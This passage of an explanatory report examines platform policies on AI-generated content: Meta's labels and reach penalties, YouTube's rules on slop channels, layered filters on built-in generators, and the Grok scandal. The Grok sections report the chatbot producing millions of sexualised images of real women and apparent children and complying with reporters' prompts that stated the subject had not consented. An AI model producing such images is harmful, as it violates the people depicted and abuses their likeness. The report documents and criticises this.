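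Meta also has labels for whole accounts. Instagram tells accounts that feature an AI persona to add an "AI-generated profile" label, but creators who use AI tools and appear as themselves don't need one, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Facebook has a similar label for Pages.

Meta treats adverts differently from ordinary posts. In July 2026 it put an AI disclosure for adverts in the "About this ad" panel, which users open from the three-dot menu, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds updated disclosure tags for AI-generated ads* (2026). Somebody watching a cloned politician recommend an investment scheme is unlikely to look there. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) suggests that people rarely tap for more information. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels on ordinary posts over a trillion times,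 and users clicked on them or took some other action over 60 million times, or about once for every 17,000 views. The label itself may have told most people all they wanted to know, but the figures suggest that few people would open a menu to find a disclosure.

### "Made with AI" on real photographs

Meta began adding its "Made with AI" label to a wider range of posts in May 2024, and photographers soon found it on their own work. Eric Paré makes light paintings, which are long-exposure photographs in which a moving lamp draws shapes in the dark. Instagram labelled his pictures from the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia, even though he had also posted a photograph of the image on the camera's screen. Paré told PetaPixel that the pictures had gone through an AI program that reduces noise, the grain that appears in dark photographs (*Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and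 Needs to Go*, 2024). The label was especially insulting because the pictures look unreal as a result of the work that went into them.

PetaPixel then tested which edits triggered the label. One of its journalists used Generative Fill, an AI tool in Photoshop, to remove a tiny speck from the sky in a beach photograph shot on film. Instagram labelled the photograph "Made with AI". Removing the same speck with older Photoshop tools did not trigger the label. Neither did removing it with Generative Remove, a newer AI tool that added no C2PA data to the file at the time. When the journalist used Generative Fill to replace a dog with a kitten, Instagram applied the same label as it had for the speck.

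PetaPixel concluded that Instagram was only reading metadata. If so, each label was accurate in a narrow sense, because an AI tool had changed the file. But viewers took "Made with AI" to mean that no camera had been involved. A better detector wouldn't solve this problem, as it might a classifier's false alarms. Meta had to decide how much AI editing viewers needed to know about.

Parsons proposed that platforms label an image as AI-made only if it is "wholly AI generated", and let viewers look up the details of any edits. In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" but did not change which pictures received it. In September it moved the label for AI-edited content into the post's menu. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described this change as less punishing for photographers.

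Under the new rule, the notice goes into the menu whether an AI edit removes a speck of dust or puts a weapon in somebody's hand. *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content* warned that people could find it harder to avoid being misled as the editing tools on new phones get more convincing. That seems to me a fair criticism of where Meta drew the line, because the size of an edit doesn't determine its importance, and metadata about which tool someone used are little help in judging either.

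The complaints came back two years later, in September 2026, when Instagram users reported that pictures they had edited with ordinary tools, including the background remover in the design program Canva, were labelled as AI while AI-generated images went unlabelled. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) suggests that Meta's software may be reacting to metadata or traces of processing. The Spanish news site Qué! also reported both kinds of error in *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026). These are users' complaints, so they don't show how common the errors are.

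Photographers tend to draw a harsher conclusion. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* argues that labels based on metadata depend on a signal "the trustworthy attach and the untrustworthy remove". A forger who knows about the metadata can strip it to avoid the label that an honest photographer gets for fixing a speck. This is the best objection to relying on Content Credentials alone, but it's less persuasive against labelling as a whole, because much realistic AI content comes from people who aren't trying to hide anything and will leave the metadata in place.

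### Three billion labels, and more automatic ones

TikTok said in July 2026 that it had labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated. An earlier count, reported in the Daily Mirror's *TikTok announces updates designed to increase transparency around AIGC*, was 1.3 billion. TikTok has read Content Credentials from other companies' tools since May 2024. By then it had been labelling the output of its own tools for over a year, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024).

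TikTok's three billion labels are hard to interpret without knowing how many AI videos people posted. Based on removal figures reported by ITWeb, users upload roughly 35 billion videos every three months, so all the labels TikTok had ever applied would cover less than a tenth of one quarter's uploads. That could be because most TikTok videos contain no realistic AI content, or because TikTok misses a lot of it. Audits are more informative because the researchers know which posts should have a label. In Indicator's first audit, five platforms labelled only about a third of the test posts.

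Platforms now rely more on their own detection. In October 2026 YouTube began showing an "AI" label on songs that its systems classify as made primarily with generative AI, such as those with a generated composition and vocals. Listeners can tap the label for a short explanation. Hutchinson's *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (2026) reports that the labels started in YouTube Music and will extend to the main app, and that YouTube is working with music companies to improve its detection tools. A musician who uses AI only to clean up a recording shouldn't get the label, because AI must be the main source of the song, and this avoids the trouble Meta had with the speck of dust.

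X is trying to make automatic labels easier to dispute. In November 2026 its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples of labels that explain how someone used AI in a post and why X's system flagged it. Creators who know the reason can respond more specifically, and X hopes to use their responses to train the system. Hutchinson's *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026) warns that false positives could still annoy creators. The explanations should help most with mistakes like the one over Canva's background remover, where the creator knows which edit caused the problem. They would help less if the only explanation were a high classifier score, since it is hard to prove that you didn't use AI.

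### Labels for pictures that came from a camera

Some people would label real photographs instead. According to Tom's Guide's *Instagram says AI killed the curated feed*, Mosseri has suggested that camera makers cryptographically sign pictures at the moment of capture, so that the file contains evidence that a real device took it at a particular time and place. PetaPixel made a similar proposal in 2024 after testing Meta's label. Google built support for Content Credentials into its Pixel 10 phone in 2025, and Sony added it to some of its cameras.

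Instagram now has a "Captured with a camera" label for content that it can verify in this way, including pictures with minor edits, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). The label is attractive because photographers benefit from keeping proof that their pictures are real. This reverses the incentive Fstoppers complained about, which is that people who post AI fakes benefit from removing an AI marker. Paré would presumably have welcomed such a label.

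If viewers learn to distrust pictures that lack a camera label, they will distrust a lot of genuine footage, such as a resident's video of a real flood filmed on an old phone. Most people don't own a camera that signs its pictures, and a signature can disappear in a screenshot or a re-upload, just as an AI record can. Camera labels are therefore more useful at first for news agencies and professional photographers, who can choose their equipment and keep their original files, than for the witnesses who often film an event first.

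A camera's signature doesn't prove that a photograph's caption is true. Someone could post a signed photograph of a real flood with the wrong town or year. Showing viewers the recorded time and place would expose the lie, but it would also reveal where the photographer was standing, which a person filming soldiers or police may have good reason to hide.

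## The case for limiting the reach and income of AI-made posts

An AI-generated video of a flood can carry an accurate label and still reach a million strangers and earn money for the person who posted it. Some critics think this is the main problem. They argue that bad AI content finds an audience because platforms recommend it, and that people produce so much of it because platforms pay for views. They think platforms should leave these posts online but stop promoting or paying for them.

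Limiting a post's reach and income is milder than removing it, because the uploader can still publish and followers can still watch. Like labelling, it doesn't require the platform to find out whether the events shown in the post happened.

### Why a content farm needs recommendations

A feed on Instagram or YouTube mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. To choose the strangers' posts, a platform typically gathers a pool of candidates, scores each one on how likely the user is predicted to watch or share it, and shows those with the highest scores. If the first viewers respond well, the platform shows the post to more people. A reach limit either lowers a post's score or removes it from the pool.

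Content farms, which mass-produce posts to earn money from views, depend on this system, while someone who posts holiday pictures for friends barely needs it. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels that imitated news reports with synthetic hosts and automated narration, and sometimes inserted invented events. The channels had close to two million subscribers and nearly two billion views. Subscribers alone would have had to watch about a thousand videos each to produce that total, so most viewers were probably non-subscribers who found the videos through YouTube's recommendations or search results.

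Limiting reach can make a content farm unprofitable with little effect on ordinary users. Suppose a farm spends $20 on a video that gets 100,000 views, 95% of them through recommendations, and earns $1 per thousand views, or $100 in total. Without recommendations, the video gets 5,000 views and earns $5, so the farm loses $15. A person who shares a picture with 200 friends might lose a few views from strangers, but no money.

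But the farm can still profit if the platform misses enough of its videos. If the platform catches a share *d* of them before they spread, the average video earns 100 − 95*d* dollars, and the farm loses money only when *d* is above about 84%. If a better generator cuts the cost of a video to $10, the platform has to catch about 95%. That seems unachievable for platforms that labelled only about a third of the posts in Indicator's first audit.

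Penalties on whole accounts are therefore much more powerful than penalties on single posts. Suppose the platform catches 30% of the farm's videos and restricts the account after catching three. On average, the account posts about ten videos before everything it posts loses its reach. The operator can open another account, but has to build an audience again.

Platforms can also make AI slop less profitable by cutting payments to its creators. Stuff's *YouTube cracks down on AI slop* (2026) suggests that creators who flood the site with slop might stop if it no longer brings them a solid income. Cutting payments won't deter a propagandist whose money comes from elsewhere, or a seller who uses free videos to promote a supplement.

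Limits might also help honest creators, who compete with AI-made posts for viewers. Nate Eaton, a journalist in Idaho who covers real trials on YouTube, told Courthouse News for *Generative justice* that AI-generated court videos are a nuisance and that some have millions of views. Eaton is selective about which cases he covers, while a channel that invents trials can publish any number of them.

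Reach limits do little when a post can cause harm without being recommended to strangers. The woman in the intimate deepfake may care most about it being seen by classmates or colleagues who already follow the account that posted it. The maker of the investment advert pays for its audience, so losing free recommendations would hardly matter.

### Meta's penalties for hiding AI use

In May 2026 Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts that often post AI content. The label had no effect on reach. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* remarked that if Meta really wanted to build trust, it could require the labels or "even throttle accounts that decline to use them". Three months later Meta did roughly that for accounts that feature an AI-generated person.

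Journalists had by then found many of these accounts. Net Influencer mentions a *WIRED* investigation of more than two dozen apparently AI-generated men who promoted a dating app. Some of their accounts reportedly sent users direct messages to get them to sign up. *The New York Times* had identified hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness figures who promoted supplements or made health claims.

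Under the August rule, an account that features an AI persona must carry the "AI-generated profile" label. If Instagram detects such an account without the label, it treats the account's content as "non-recommendable", which also affects what the account can earn, according to MediaPost. iGeeksBlog's *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles* explains that the creator can restore eligibility by turning on the label or appealing through the app's Account Status page. Existing followers still see the posts, but ContentGrip's *Instagram links AI profile disclosure to recommendation reach* notes that the account can lose access to the parts of the app where new people discover it.

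The rule of 2 December 2026 extended this penalty to individual posts, whoever makes them. Meta already required labels on realistic AI video and audio, but had warned on its help page only that there "may be penalties" for leaving them off. The requirement now also covers photorealistic images, and it applies when people could reasonably mistake a post for an authentic recording. Stylised work and minor AI edits are exempt.

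When Meta detects a realistic AI post without a label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the creator that its reach is limited. On Instagram, the post disappears from Explore, suggested Reels and main-feed recommendations but stays visible to followers, according to *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* (Faisal, 2026). The creator can add the label or ask for a review to make the post eligible for recommendation again. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators who repeatedly fail to label such posts face restrictions on their entire profile or Page. Facebook also limits the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person unless they carry a new "AI-generated Page" tag.

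Lacsina notes in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that adding the label doesn't in itself reduce a post's reach. This gives creators a sensible incentive to disclose their use of AI, because they lose nothing by being honest and risk the whole account by concealing it. But it also means that a video of a flood that never happened can be recommended again as soon as its maker admits to using AI. A content farm can also keep operating if it labels everything it posts.

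Meta's promise also can't cover how viewers react. If people scroll past posts with an AI label, the feed will predict less interest in them and show them to fewer people anyway. A farm would then still have a reason to hide its use of AI.

### Penalties for low quality

YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators in its Partner Program, but not for videos that are repetitive or mass-produced. In July 2025 it renamed this rule from "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content", and said such videos had always been ineligible for payment.

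A year later YouTube clarified the rule again. According to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), channels now find it harder to qualify if they are built on repetitive AI-generated videos, emotionally manipulative content, or AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics. The online video news site Tubefilter reports that YouTube also renamed the rule "Generic or Repetitive Content". A YouTube spokesperson told the site, "This is not a new policy", and described the change as clearer guidance for creators. If so, the July 2026 change was smaller than many headlines suggested, although clearer guidance may still help creators avoid a penalty.

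A creator who discloses AI use in every video could still lose income under this rule because the videos are nearly identical. Someone who spends months on a realistic AI film and releases it without disclosing the AI use breaks YouTube's disclosure rule, but probably not this one.

YouTube's *Spam Policy* goes further by banning the use of AI or other automated tools to "churn out high volumes of similar content with minimal changes". Its example is a channel whose videos all have the same background music and repetitive AI imagery, with an AI-written script read aloud. YouTube can stop such a channel's payments, remove its videos or close the channel.

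In the summer of 2026, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its public video feed, according to Gamble in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. LinkedIn lets users report a post because it "Seems like AI slop". Such a report gives LinkedIn a reader's opinion of the post, but no proof of how it was written.

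| Rule | What brings the penalty | Penalty | Would disclosure avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram profiles, August 2026 | AI persona without the profile label | No recommendations, which also affects income | Yes |
| Facebook and Instagram posts, December 2026 | Realistic AI content without a label | No recommendations for the post, and for repeat offenders the whole account | Yes |
| YouTube payments | Generic or repetitive videos | No advertising income | No |
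| YouTube spam | Floods of similar videos | Loss of income, videos or the channel | No |
| Snapchat Spotlight | Wholly AI-generated video | No recommendations | No |

Instagram would let the satire with the pigeon keep its reach, but Snapchat would keep it off Spotlight if AI made the whole clip, however funny it is. Snapchat's rule is easy to state, but it seriously disadvantages the very people who use AI openly and with some care.

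YouTube's approach is better aimed at slop. Software can measure repetition across a channel without knowing whether AI made each video, so the rule still works when a generator leaves no mark. But the rule is vague. Daily chess puzzles and weather forecasts also repeat similar content with small changes, so somebody has to decide whether the changes are worth watching.

### The fake courtrooms on YouTube

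One AI-generated video shows a judge sentencing an unnaturally large man to 6,700 years in prison while armed deputies surround him, bound to a chair. Another shows a courtroom cheering as a judge dismisses the case against a woman who saved her neighbour's children. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers*, published in February 2026, identified 24 YouTube channels that exclusively or mainly posted AI-generated courtroom, legal or police bodycam videos. Together they had over 1.7 billion views. This total excludes one channel with over 800 million views because it had only recently moved into the genre.

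Some of the videos depicted real people. Two channels showed a deepfake of Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted Donald Trump, sitting at a desk and predicting legal trouble for Trump and his allies. These videos had recently drawn more than a million views. Other channels mixed invented scenes with real bodycam or courtroom footage, which made the videos harder to judge.

Some videos had YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice, but several channels used AI labels inconsistently or not at all, and some AI videos carried the label "Auto-dubbed". A rule like Meta's would have applied to the unlabelled videos if the software had detected them, but it would have let the labelled ones keep their recommendations, even though they came from the same sort of business.

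YouTube banned six channels and stopped payments to four others in response to the investigation, according to Indicator's *AI labels*, an index of its reporting on the subject. So at least 14 of the 24 channels received neither penalty at that point. In August, Thompson (2026) reported in *Prebunk*, for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, that courtroom videos with over-the-top villains were still going viral and that many were AI-generated. YouTube's bans presumably hurt the operators it caught, but they didn't make the format unprofitable enough for others to abandon it.

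### Do platforms want to cut off content that makes money?

Platforms sell advertising around popular videos, including bad ones. Ending a creator's share of that income doesn't by itself stop YouTube from earning money on the same videos. Platforms also offer their own AI generators, and Gamble finds it interesting that they are adding guardrails while still pushing AI across their products.

The platforms reply that they object to deception and spam, not to AI itself. Matt Halprin, who runs trust and safety at YouTube, says AI can be a useful tool in some areas. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has promised to reduce low-quality AI content by building on the company's systems against spam and clickbait. Mohan has also written that more than a million channels use AI every day, so a blanket penalty would affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

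In December 2025, YouTube banned Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels with more than a billion combined views that made AI-generated trailers for unreleased films. heise online's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers* gives spam and misleading metadata as the reasons.

A larger group of channels followed in January 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) reports that Kapwing, a video-editing company that tracks AI slop, found at least 18 channels that had disappeared or no longer showed their videos. One had more than 1.2 billion views for what Kapwing called low-quality videos about *Dragon Ball*, a Japanese cartoon. Another summary of Kapwing's findings, *YouTube responds after deleting popular “AI slop” channels with millions of subscribers*, counts 11 bans and six emptied channels, with 4.72 billion views and 35 million subscribers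 in total. If YouTube cared only about advertising revenue, it would probably have left these channels alone.

Other penalties reflect less well on YouTube because they followed press investigations. YouTube acted on the courtroom channels after Indicator investigated them. It cut payments to five channels with AI videos for children after *The New York Times* presented its findings, according to *YouTube strikes down channels after investigation into “bizarre” AI content for kids*. In September 2026, it closed 20 channels after an article about "ghost creators", actors who read scripts while posing as independent commentators. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) had named 13 of the channels, and YouTube found seven related ones.

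We can't see how many channels YouTube closed without a journalist alerting it, so these cases don't prove that it only reacts to bad publicity. But channels with this many views should be among the easiest for YouTube to find. The ghost creators are a good argument for rules about spam, because they used real actors, whom a detector for synthetic faces would not have flagged.

Critics have more evidence against Meta. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the December rule effectively, since its platforms are full of AI-generated fake veterans and faith healers, and *Futurism* repeatedly found that Meta failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Meta staff told *The Guardian* that the company's shift to automated moderation was a "mess". Meta disputed this and said AI had helped.

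### When the detector is wrong

In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs, which mainly insulted the photographers. Since December 2026, a similar mistake can cause a photographer to lose their audience.

Hutchinson expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives, and Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right". Instagram therefore notifies users and offers a review, which is better than demoting posts silently. But a photographer whose genuine picture is wrongly flagged can either wait for a review or make the picture eligible again by falsely declaring it AI-generated. Even a successful review may come too late for a picture of that day's protest.

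If enough people accept a wrong AI label to keep their reach, Meta will record them as creators who forgot to disclose, and its detector will look more accurate than it is. Meta could guard against this by checking a random sample of flagged posts, including those whose creators never complained.

Failing to detect AI-made posts favours dishonest users. Meta admits that it can't identify every such post, and a forger can strip the metadata from a fake. The account-level penalty partly makes up for this, since a content farm has to escape detection repeatedly. But it also makes repeated false positives more serious, because a photographer whose usual editing software triggers the detector could lose recommendations for every picture on the account.

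### Checking a reach limit from outside

Kapwing could count the channels YouTube closed because anyone can see that a closed channel is gone. A demoted post stays online, and to everyone except the platform and the notified creator, it looks like a post that few people liked.

Researchers could publish matched posts with and without labels and compare their views. But views of similar posts vary widely for other reasons, so researchers would need many posts to detect anything smaller than a very large drop in views. They would also be showing realistic fakes to strangers, which is hard to justify if the fake shows a flood.

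Meta's published figures aren't enough to judge the December rule. Meta reports how much content carried an "AI info" label, but it counts only posts on which a user saw or tapped the label, and it calls the data "a snapshot in time". The figures don't show how many unlabelled AI posts Meta missed or demoted. Outsiders would need to know how many posts Meta limited, how many reviews creators requested and what share they won. They would also need an estimate of how much unlabelled AI content Meta kept recommending.

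## The case for controls on platforms' own AI tools

Platforms apply labels, reach limits and removals after someone posts content. If a platform's own AI tool made the image, the company had an earlier chance to stop it. People who want controls on built-in generators think platforms should take that chance, because a company that runs both the generator and the feed controls how a harmful image is made and how it spreads.

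When someone uploads a picture from an outside app, the platform gets a finished file and often no reliable record of its origin. With a built-in generator, the company has the user's request, any photograph they want to alter and their account details before the new image exists. Being able to act at that point helps most with intimate deepfakes, which do harm as soon as anyone else sees them.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European NGO, makes this case against X and xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok. Users needed no tricks to get sexualised images of real people, so xAI could have foreseen the abuse. X had also put Grok where its output was public by default and one click away from more than 500 million users. Because the two companies have the same owner, X can't treat Grok as an outside supplier's product.

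Most platforms with such tools accept some responsibility for them, at least in the written policies that Gao and colleagues surveyed.

### What each layer of a filter can catch

A company can shape a model before release by choosing its training data and fine-tuning it to refuse some requests. It then adds filters that work while people use the tool. For example, a user might upload a colleague's holiday photograph to a platform's image tool and ask to see her without clothes.

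The first filter checks the request. A classifier can refuse explicit wording using little compute, since the model hasn't generated anything yet. But the wording often doesn't show whether a request is harmful. "Put her in a bikini" could refer to a cartoon character, the user's own picture or a stranger's.

Platforms can also check the uploaded photograph. Software can estimate whether it shows a real person and whether that person looks like a child, and the platform can then apply a stricter rule, such as refusing any edit that makes a real person's clothing more revealing. But software cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented to the edit, because the file is the same whether a woman uploads her own picture or a man uploads it without asking her. Age estimates are also unreliable for people around 18, so a careful platform will refuse some requests involving adults.

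A classifier can check an image after the model makes it and before the user receives it. This catches nudity that the request didn't mention, but it is much less useful against false content. The flood video contains nothing that a classifier could flag, and the company can't know whether the user wants it for a film or for a hoax.

A platform can also limit accounts by capping the number of images each can make per day, suspending people who keep making abusive requests, or restricting the tool to users it can identify. These limits slow mass production and may help the police find an offender, but they don't prevent someone from making a first abusive image.

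Finally, the tool can mark what it makes with Content Credentials, an invisible watermark or a visible notice. The company knows that its own generator made the file, so it doesn't have to guess whether the file is AI-generated. Marking is the most useful control for the flood video, but it is almost no help to the woman in the holiday photograph.

Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If the request check stops 90% of abusive attempts and the output check stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. In practice the share is probably higher, because an ambiguous case that gets past one check is more likely to get past the next. And 1% of three million attempts is still 30,000 images, so a platform also needs to avoid encouraging the attempts.

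Filters also block some lawful speech. A tool that refuses to depict any real politician would refuse to make both the investment advert and the satire with the pigeon.

### What users could do with Grok on X

Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to a woman's post, mention Grok and ask it to change her photograph. The altered picture would then appear publicly under her post. AI Forensics found that 95% of the Grok mentions it collected were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the people asking for images appeared to be men.

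xAI had already shown some enthusiasm for sexual content. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's own website that allowed adult material, including full nudity. On X, requests to undress people increased through December, and a one-click editing feature arrived late that month, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*.

Then, on 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. Users asked it to undress women and children in pictures or put them in sexual positions. Some targets were actresses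 and influencers, while others seemed to be ordinary users. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under a picture of herself. Some requests were cruel in other ways, and Indicator describes one that added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

Musk's response, on 3 January, was that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X changed the tool itself in two rounds:

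- On 9 January (Conger and colleagues give the 8th), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers.
- On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This applied to subscribers too, according to DW.

The subscriber rule was a weak safeguard. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that payment details don't reliably identify abusers because people can easily give false information. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards, which led AI Forensics to complain that X had monetised the restriction. The rule did reduce the number of images considerably, though.

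X also said in the later announcement that it would block some image generation by location. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that the new limits apply where such images are illegal. Neither round covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

### How 20,000 images became an estimate of three million

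The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It used AI tools to identify sexualised images, and reviewers confirmed those that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts.

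CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images (64.975%) as sexualised, and 101 (0.505%) as sexualised images of children. It multiplied these shares by the total number of images, which the results imply was about 4.62 million, to estimate 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts these totals to 190 sexualised images a minute, with one of a child every 41 seconds.

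CCDH's figure of 23,000 images of children is an estimate scaled up from the 101 it found. Because that count is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 19,000 to 28,000. The equivalent uncertainty for the three million is only about 30,000 either way, and the definition of "sexualised" matters far more. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include a picture a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit, and might include one of an invented character.

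The figure for children is also easy to overstate. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images of people who look like children. Many of these may be illegal, depending on what each image shows and the country's law.

Two other groups examined Grok's output independently.

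| Who measured | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

The estimates differ about as much as their definitions would suggest. *The New York Times* left out men and children and called its estimate conservative. The rough agreement is useful because CCDH has been in conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Even by the lowest estimate, Grok publicly posted well over a million sexualised images of women in nine days. None of the three studies could check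 consent for each image, so the number made without consent is unknown.

### What tests found after the restrictions

On X itself, the restrictions seem to have worked fairly well. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The drop came around or before X's second announcement, so X may have changed the filter before announcing the change. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, although it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

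The results were much worse on Grok's standalone service than on its public account. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the standalone service and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The conversations show that the service would make such images, but people may have shared them because they were explicit, so we can't infer from them what a typical user does.

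The most direct test came from Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person hadn't consented. In some cases they said the person was a victim of abuse, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later. In 31 of the first round's 45 cases, the reporters had said that the subject was vulnerable or would feel humiliated.

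The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance, because there were so few prompts. The reporters chose prompts that resembled real abuse, so neither percentage describes ordinary use. Software can't normally detect a lack of consent, but in these cases the user had stated it in the prompt, so a filter on requests should have easily caught them.

Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts and warned the reporters about non-consensual content. This is the best evidence that Grok's failures weren't inherent to the technology. It is weaker evidence that Meta's and YouTube's own tools are safe, because one set of prompts isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and a test of Google's system doesn't necessarily cover the video tools that YouTube, which Google owns, offers creators.

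Meta and Google also mark what their generators make, but other platforms often fail to read the marks, as IPTC found.

In June 2026, five months after xAI announced its restrictions, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that some of this material became unavailable after *Wired* asked about it. An image that is still online may predate a filter, so this finding is as much evidence about xAI's moderation of its own site as about the generator. InternetUA also reports that Canada's privacy commissioner had reached a preliminary view that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had not yet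 seen evidence that the new limits worked.

### The cases against X and xAI

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok's features on its platform, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission will also examine whether X had to send it a separate risk report before launching the features. The case is therefore about X's preparation and doesn't require the Commission to judge three million images.

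The Commission already knew of possible problems with Grok in September 2025, when it sent X questions about the chatbot, some of them about antisemitic output, according to IT-Online.

By 3 December 2026 the Commission still hadn't announced a decision. Vergnolle finds that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. That argument seems strong for Grok's public account, which existed only on X. It is harder to apply to Grok's own website and app, which AI Forensics says the Act didn't cover at the time.

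In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in a separate case over its blue checkmarks, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. X is challenging the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That dispute gives some idea of the pressure the Commission would face if it also fined X over Grok.

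Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation on 12 January 2026. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). This gap in the law left only X under investigation. Ofcom then planned a behavioural audit for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts Ofcom controlled.

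The case was still open when Ofcom updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom had found that accounts without a completed age check could still access some pornographic material behind X's age gates. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside its assessment of X's duties to children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content, such as intimate images shared without consent.

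If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke those duties, it will issue a provisional notice. X can then respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. Nine months is a long time to reach this point, given that X posted the images publicly.

Some victims and governments have gone to court instead. Jess Asato, a British MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, is suing xAI over sexualised images and an abusive video of her that she says Grok made. She wants xAI to delete the images and prevent Grok from making more (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026). News broke on 23 November 2026 that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon had sued X and SpaceX, now X's parent company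 (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states allege that the companies built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

xAI puts the responsibility on users. Its terms say that they "own and are responsible for" what Grok makes, and in July 2026 the company sued one of them over child sexual abuse material. Masnick and Bode (2026) note that police have also arrested several people for making such material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. The people who typed those requests deserve much of the blame. But an arrest comes after the image exists, and xAI could have refused to make it. It also matters that the images on X came from the company's own account. A maker of photo software doesn't publish its customers' pictures for them.

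### Banning the tools

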